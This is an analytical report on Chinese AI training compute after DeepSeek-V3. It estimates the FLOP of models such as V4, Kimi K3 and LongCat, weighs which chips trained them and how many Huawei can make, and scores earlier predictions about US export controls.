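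The run is even weaker evidence of China's computing capacity, because it doesn't show how many other companies had chips, how many models they could train at once, or how many people they could serve. Atalan mentions three other Chinese laboratories that announced models at about the same time and said these could match OpenAI's o1. Several strong models from different companies are better evidence of national capacity than one cheap model, but a count of the chips would be better still.

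### Two opposite mistakes

The $5.6 million figure leaves out the experiments that come before a final training run, but some people treated it as the cost of the whole effort. Hotham, for example, wrote that DeepSeek's developers claimed to have built the R1 chatbot for that amount, and asked whether cutting-edge AI now needed only a fraction of the money and computing. On this view, export controls look nearly useless because almost any company could afford such a model. But the controls also limit the earlier experiments.

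Others took a large fleet as proof that the cheap run was a sham. Elon Musk replied "Obviously" when Alexandr Wang said DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s (McKenna, 2025, *Everyone is freaking out about Chinese AI startup DeepSeek*). Palmer Luckey, founder of the defence company Anduril, called the $5 million number "bogus" (IBTimes UK, *Palmer Luckey Accuses DeepSeek Of Lying About AI Model Costs*). David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, pointed to evidence that DeepSeek had spent far more on its models than press reports suggested (Fox Business, *Trump's AI czar flags report questioning DeepSeek's cost of developing AI models*). Sacks was probably right about the spending, but higher spending doesn't make the published GPU-hours false.

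Others besides Wang described the 50,000 chips as all of one type. Heim and Huang wrote of 50,000 H800s, and Amodei said "50,000 H100's" in interviews before correcting himself in his essay.

McKenna quotes a more careful critic, the investor Gavin Baker, who noticed that DeepSeek had excluded earlier research from its figure. Baker concluded that a $6 million run is possible only for a laboratory that has already spent hundreds of millions of dollars on research and has much larger clusters. That estimate of research spending may be right for DeepSeek as a whole, but it is too high for V3 alone, whose development probably took $18 million to $45 million of computing.

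A large hidden stock of chips would also be an odd argument for the controls. Rush Doshi, in Froman (2025), *DeepSeek: Making Sense of the Reaction—and Overreaction*, describes "downplayers" who believed that DeepSeek had a covert supply of advanced chips and that controls would still work because future AI would need more computing. If DeepSeek got 10,000 banned H100s, the controls failed to stop a purchase almost five times the size of the V3 cluster. That would be a reason to enforce them better, but it would also make it less certain that better enforcement is possible.

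### What would separate the predictions

Benchmark scores alone can't show which of these arguments is right. A Chinese model a few months behind the best American one could fit any of them, depending on how many chips its developer had and how fast that number was growing.

| Argument | Prediction | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The controls backfired | Chinese models keep pace although their developers have little computing | The models keep pace only after their developers get many more chips, or they fall behind |
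| The controls had not yet taken effect | The gap grows as Chinese companies run short of good chips | Chinese computing falls further behind, but the models do not |
| Efficiency and scale multiply | Developers with the most computing keep the best models and serve the most users | A developer with much less computing takes the lead and keeps it |

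## Chinese training runs since 2025 and how the predictions fared

By late 2026 Chinese developers had published enough about their newer models to test these predictions on compute as well as benchmark scores. The table below shows estimated pre-training compute for the main models since V3, calculated at 6 FLOP per active parameter per token. The V4 figures come from DeepSeek's report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The figures for Kimi K3 and for LongCat 2.0, a model from the delivery company Meituan, come from *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* (Tech Buzz China and Cunningham, 2026). The other rows use figures that Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) gave for their own models.

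| Model | Released | Active parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 2,048 H800s |
| Alibaba Qwen3-235B | April 2025 | 22 billion | 36 trillion | 4.8 × 10^24 | Unclear |
| Moonshot Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 | H800s |
| Zhipu GLM-4.5 | July 2025 | 32 billion | 23 trillion | 4.4 × 10^24 | Unclear |
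| Zhipu GLM-5 | February 2026 | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 6.8 × 10^24 | Unclear |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | April 2026 | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 | Unclear, probably Nvidia |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 | Unclear, probably Nvidia |
| Meituan LongCat 2.0 | June 2026 | 48 billion on average | Over 35 trillion | 1.0 × 10^25 | Over 50,000 Chinese chips |
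| Moonshot Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 104 billion | 35 trillion (assumed) | 2.2 × 10^25 | Unclear, probably Nvidia |

The figure for K3 is the least certain, because Moonshot did not say how much text it trained the model on. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham assumed 35 trillion tokens, the amount used for LongCat, and give a slightly higher total of 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. MiniMax's M1 and Baidu's ERNIE 4.5, both released openly in June 2025, have 46 billion and 47 billion active parameters. Training each on as much text as V3 would have taken a little over 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

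The Chinese runs of 2025 therefore used 0.9 to 1.5 times as much compute as V3's run did. DeepSeek built V3.1 and V3.2 on V3's base model that year and released its next base models with V4. V4-Pro came 16 months after V3 and used about three times as much compute, which is growth of about 2.3-fold a year. At the 4.6-fold yearly growth that CSIS cited for leading models, the increase would have been nearly eightfold. V4-Flash used a quarter less compute than V3, yet its base model beat V3.2's on most benchmarks in DeepSeek's internal tests.

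These totals leave out post-training, which has become a larger part of training. For V4, DeepSeek trained a separate specialist model for each field, such as mathematics or coding, and then trained a single model to imitate them all. At the end of July it released an update of V4-Flash that kept the same size and architecture but had more post-training. According to DeepSeek, the update substantially outperformed the April version of V4-Pro on several agent and coding benchmarks.

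Published prices are even less informative about the later models. The V4 report gives neither GPU-hours nor a price in its abstract or introduction, where the V3 report gave both. MiniMax published a price for M1, $534,700 for three weeks on 512 H800s, but that covers only the reinforcement learning, as does DeepSeek's figure for R1. If V4-Pro's pre-training was as efficient as V3's, it took the equivalent of 7.9 million H800-hours, or about $16 million at $2 an hour. V3's cluster would have needed more than five months to do the same work.

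### The largest American runs

Leading American companies rarely publish parameter or token counts, so comparisons rest on outside estimates. Epoch AI estimated in its model database that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, including a very large amount of reinforcement learning. That is about 50 times what V4-Pro's pre-training used and 23 times what K3's used, and later American models may have used more.

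According to the unconfirmed transcript, Liang told his investors in May 2026 that the largest models had about 800 billion active parameters, while Chinese ones had tens of billions. Training a model with 800 billion active parameters on as much text as V4-Pro would take 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP, or 16 times as much as V4-Pro took. On either estimate, no run in the table comes close to the largest American ones. Even K3 used only about a quarter of the 10^26 FLOP that triggered reporting to the US government under a 2023 executive order.

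### Which chips trained V4

When DeepSeek released the V4 preview on 24 April 2026, it said it had optimised the model for Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei said V4 would run on its Ascend 950 systems, and Reuters later reported that DeepSeek had used Ascend chips for part of the training. But as Tech Buzz China and Cunningham point out, Huawei did not say which stage of training, and the stages make very different demands on the chips.

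They found no evidence that DeepSeek pre-trained V4 on Huawei chips, and they think that both DeepSeek and Moonshot still keep Nvidia hardware for their most important runs. The transcript may support this. In it, Liang tells investors that DeepSeek trained "V3" on Nvidia cards but with software built on TileLang, a programming language that makes code less dependent on Nvidia. That description fits V4 better, since the V4 report explains at length how the engineers used TileLang. The speech-recognition software may have transcribed "V4" as "V3", in which case Liang was saying that V4 was trained on Nvidia chips.

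LongCat is much better evidence that Chinese chips can handle pre-training. Meituan said that its chips had less memory than the H800's 80 gigabytes, which rules out Huawei's newer models and points to the older Ascend 910B or something similar. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that the run took 1.7 million chip-days, or about a month on 50,000 chips. That works out at about 68 trillion FLOP per second per chip, a fifth of what DeepSeek got from each H800, so the 50,000 chips did the work of about 10,000 H800s. However, the LongCat figure includes time lost to stoppages, and DeepSeek's probably does not. Meituan says it never had to roll the run back to an earlier state, but outsiders can't check this. LongCat performs below the leading models.

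The best evidence on post-training comes from outside DeepSeek. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a report from the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, describes further training of all of V4-Pro's parameters on Ascend 910C chips to make the model better at planning problems such as scheduling and transport. With the publicly available software, the chips reached only 11.7 per cent utilisation, and communication took about half of the measured time. The team rearranged the work between chips and rewrote the slowest parts of the code, which raised utilisation to 34.2 per cent, about the same percentage as V3 achieved on H800s. The model's average score on four benchmarks rose from 70.2 to 77.3 per cent.

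James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, appears to describe the same project and reports that the Shenzhen government put the cluster at about 1,000 chips. So a small Huawei cluster can post-train a model of V4-Pro's size. The Reuters report does not establish whether DeepSeek did any of its own post-training this way.

Huawei's chips are best suited to serving users, because serving often depends more on how fast a chip can read its memory than on how fast it can calculate. DeepSeek's engineers tested a new way of overlapping communication with calculation on both Nvidia and Huawei chips, and report that it made serving 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that the 16,000 Ascend chips Huawei had allocated to DeepSeek could process 11 to 17 trillion tokens a day if they mostly ran V4-Flash. The same analysts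 estimate demand from DeepSeek's paying customers at 3 to 10 trillion tokens a day, excluding its free chatbot. On these estimates, the chips could handle most of DeepSeek's paid service even if none were used for pre-training.

### Liang on the gap with the United States

Liang gave inconsistent estimates of how far China was behind the United States. In a single answer he put the lag at 12 months, then at 12 to 18 months, then at 6 to 12. He summed it up as two years behind with a twentieth of the computing, and a moment later as one to two years. *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI* (Li, 2026) reports the range as 6 to 18 months. It is unclear whether the twentieth compares DeepSeek with an American company or China with the United States.

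DeepSeek's V4 report estimates a shorter lag, of about 3 to 6 months, because V4-Pro scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and slightly lower than GPT-5.4 on standard reasoning benchmarks. That estimate compares V4 with publicly available models, on tests where DeepSeek did well. Liang told investors that the gap was larger with a big model that an American competitor had not yet released.

The earlier formula for a follower's lag gives a rough check. If methods improve threefold a year and both sides' computing grows 4.6-fold, a follower with a twentieth of the leader's computing is about 14 months behind. If the follower's computing grows only 2.3-fold, as it did for DeepSeek's largest run, the lag is about 19 months. Both fall within Liang's range but well above the 3 to 6 months in the V4 report. DeepSeek may get more out of its computing than the formula assumes, perhaps by learning from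 American models, or the benchmarks may understate the gap.

Liang blamed limited computing power for nearly all of the gap with American labs. He said Chinese researchers were as talented but had fewer chances to run experiments. He estimated that training a model as large as the biggest American ones would take 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300s or 200,000 Ascend 950s, not counting the computing needed for research. Epoch AI's comparison gives an Ascend 950 about half the arithmetic speed of an H100, so 200,000 of them would equal about 100,000 H100s. DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 at the time.

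His ratio of four Huawei chips to one GB300 seems too favourable to Huawei for training. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham find it reasonable for serving users, but estimate that a GB300 does eight to ten times as much training work as an Ascend 950. By their estimates, 50,000 GB300s could train an 800-billion-parameter model on as much text as V4-Pro used in about 33 days, while 200,000 Ascend 950s would need about 80 days. Matching the GB300s would take 400,000 to 500,000 Ascends.

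### DeepSeek's funding

DeepSeek raised 50 billion yuan (about $7 billion) in its first outside funding round in May 2026, and Liang supplied 40 per cent of it, according to The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting*. *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) also describes Liang as leading the round. In October the company raised nearly $16 billion more from large Chinese technology investors and state-backed institutions, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*.

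The October round alone is almost 2,900 times the $5.576 million figure. That ratio is a poor guide to the cost of one model, because the money also has to pay for research, staff and chips that will last for years. V4-Pro's final run, at the $16 million estimated above, would use only a thousandth of the round. But the rounds do show what DeepSeek expects to need for larger models. At Epoch AI's approximate prices, Liang's 50,000 GB300s would cost about $2 billion and his 200,000 Ascends about $4 billion, excluding networks and buildings.

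Chip supply limited DeepSeek more than money did. Liang said he would gladly spend the whole first funding round on chips within six months, and would pay somewhat above the normal price, but could not find enough to buy. He said that spending 20 billion yuan in 2026 would be an outstanding result for his purchasing department. He had said much the same in 2024.

### Huawei's output

How far Huawei can fill the gap depends on how many chips it can make. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent in computing power to 880,000 H100s. Nvidia will sell about 5.9 million faster chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei's output will therefore have less than 4 per cent of the computing power of Nvidia's, and at most 6 per cent at the extremes of Epoch AI's estimates.

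The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory beside the processor in most AI chips. About 750,000 of Huawei's chips will use a slower kind of memory that China can make in quantity. Epoch AI estimates that another 510,000 or so depend on stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory, and only about 240,000 on Chinese high-bandwidth memory. If Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Liang's 200,000 Ascends would be almost a fifth of the Ascend 950s that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

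The 4 per cent figure does not compare Chinese and American computing, because Nvidia sells to many countries, American companies also use other chips, and Chinese companies also have chips from Nvidia and smaller Chinese makers. Cambricon, for example, shipped an estimated 142,000 in 2025. On paper, Huawei's output for 2026 could still repeat V3's pre-training in about three hours. Chinese companies are short of chips for runs many times larger than V3's, for the research behind those runs, and for serving users.

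### Scoring the predictions

Each of the early-2025 arguments made several predictions, and some parts have done better than others.

| Prediction | Result by December 2026 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI now costs only a few million dollars (a common reading of the figure) | Contradicted | The 50,000 GB300s that Liang thought necessary to train one of the largest models would cost about $2 billion to buy |
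| Chinese laboratories stay close with little computing (Brookings) | Borne out | V4 was months behind, with a run perhaps a fiftieth the size of Grok 4's |
| The shortage of chips made them more efficient (Brookings, Zhang) | Undecided | Liang partly supports it, but nobody can observe DeepSeek without the controls |
| China will make leading chips (Brookings) | Undecided | The prediction has no date, and Huawei is about four years behind |
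| Chinese chips stay generations behind for years (CSIS) | Borne out so far | The Ascend 950 has half the speed of the H100 from 2022 |
| The gap in computing grows (Heim and Huang, Amodei) | Borne out | DeepSeek's largest run grew half as fast per year as leading runs had |
| Chinese models fall further behind as a result | Undecided | Estimates of the lag range from 3 months to 2 years |
| Chinese models match American ones during 2025 (Heim) | Narrowly contradicted | DeepSeek still saw a lag of 3 to 6 months in spring 2026 |
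| Developers with the most computing keep the best models (Pilz and Heim) | Borne out so far | V4-Pro trailed GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| The shortage shows mainly in serving users (Lambert, Atalan) | Undecided | Liang named demand as the limit on sales, but said the largest models would cost too much to run |
| AI smarter than almost all humans arrives in 2026 or 2027 (Amodei) | Undecided | The period he named runs for another year |

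The change in Chinese models' lag behind American ones is the hardest to judge. Amodei had put V3 at 7 to 10 months behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the V4 report gave a lag of 3 to 6 months, and Liang gave two years. These estimates use different tests and different American models, so they do not show whether Chinese models were catching up or falling behind. The gap in computing may have grown a lot while the gap between released models hardly changed, which would count against the argument that the controls only needed time.

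Defenders of the controls could reply that the controls still leak. DeepSeek was still adding Nvidia chips in 2026, so V4 can't show what a Chinese laboratory would do under controls that worked.

Liang's remarks also give the backfire argument its best support so far. He said that large companies can solve a problem by adding resources, while DeepSeek looks first for efficiency, though he also credited staff who wanted to make cheap models. He said Nvidia would be hard to replace in a normal market, but because its chips were unavailable, everybody had to make Chinese ones work. He expected software for the Chinese chips to stop being a problem within a year, but manufacturing capacity to remain one for at least three. So the controls seem to be pushing Chinese companies towards Huawei, but Huawei can't yet make enough chips for that to help them much.

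He agreed with the defenders on efficiency and scale, saying that a more efficient method lets DeepSeek train a larger model with the same amount of computing. With V4, DeepSeek used efficiency in both the ways that Heim and Huang described. It made V4-Flash better than V3 with less computing, and used three times V3's computing to make V4-Pro better still.

### What would have predicted these runs

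V3's size in FLOP was a good guide to the Chinese runs of 2025, which all came within about 50 per cent of it, but the largest runs of 2026 were three to seven times bigger. The dollar figure added only an assumed GPU rental price to the FLOP count, and it did not indicate that DeepSeek would soon seek billions of dollars.

An estimate of DeepSeek's chip fleet would have given a better prediction, because the company sizes its models to what its chips can handle. Liang told investors that he starts with the resources the company has and works out how large a model it can train. The next table compares the computing that different fleets could do in 60 days, at V3's speed per chip, with the 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP of V4-Pro.

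| Fleet before the 2026 deliveries | H100-equivalents | FLOP in 60 days |
|---|---|---|
| V3's cluster | 2,048 | 3.6 × 10^24 |
| Low end of the range implied by Liang | 5,000 | 8.9 × 10^24 |
| High end of the range implied by Liang | 10,000 | 1.8 × 10^25 |
| Patel and colleagues' estimate | 24,500 | 4.4 × 10^25 |
| Wang's 50,000 H100s | 50,000 | 8.9 × 10^25 |

V4-Pro's training run is about the size expected from a fleet of 5,000 to 10,000 H100-equivalents. A fleet of 50,000 H100s would have suggested a run about nine times as large. This is only moderate evidence about the fleet, since DeepSeek also needed chips for experiments and for its users, and might have preferred a model that was cheap to serve. The lower fleet estimates also became public only after V4 came out.

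For the country as a whole, chip shipments are the more useful number. They become visible months before the models trained on those chips, and memory supply can be visible even earlier. Based on Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's output, for example, it is unlikely that any Chinese company will train a model as large as the largest American ones on Huawei chips in 2026. But shipment figures exclude smuggled chips and computing rented abroad, and chip counts need to be adjusted for the speed the chips reach in training. Without that adjustment, a reader would have overestimated the computing power of Meituan's 50,000-chip cluster about fivefold.

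Active parameters and training tokens give the best measure of a training run's compute, but only after the model is released. Before then, they can be used to estimate it. Liang said DeepSeek might start training a model with about 150 billion active parameters at the end of 2026 at the earliest. If that model were trained on 33 trillion tokens, as V4-Pro was, it would take about 3 × 10^25 FLOP, three times as much as V4-Pro but still far less than Grok 4.

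Spending shows what a company intends to do, and DeepSeek's funding pointed to larger training runs well before any had begun. But spending predicts compute less reliably for a Chinese company than for an American one, because the Chinese company may have the money long before it can get the chips.
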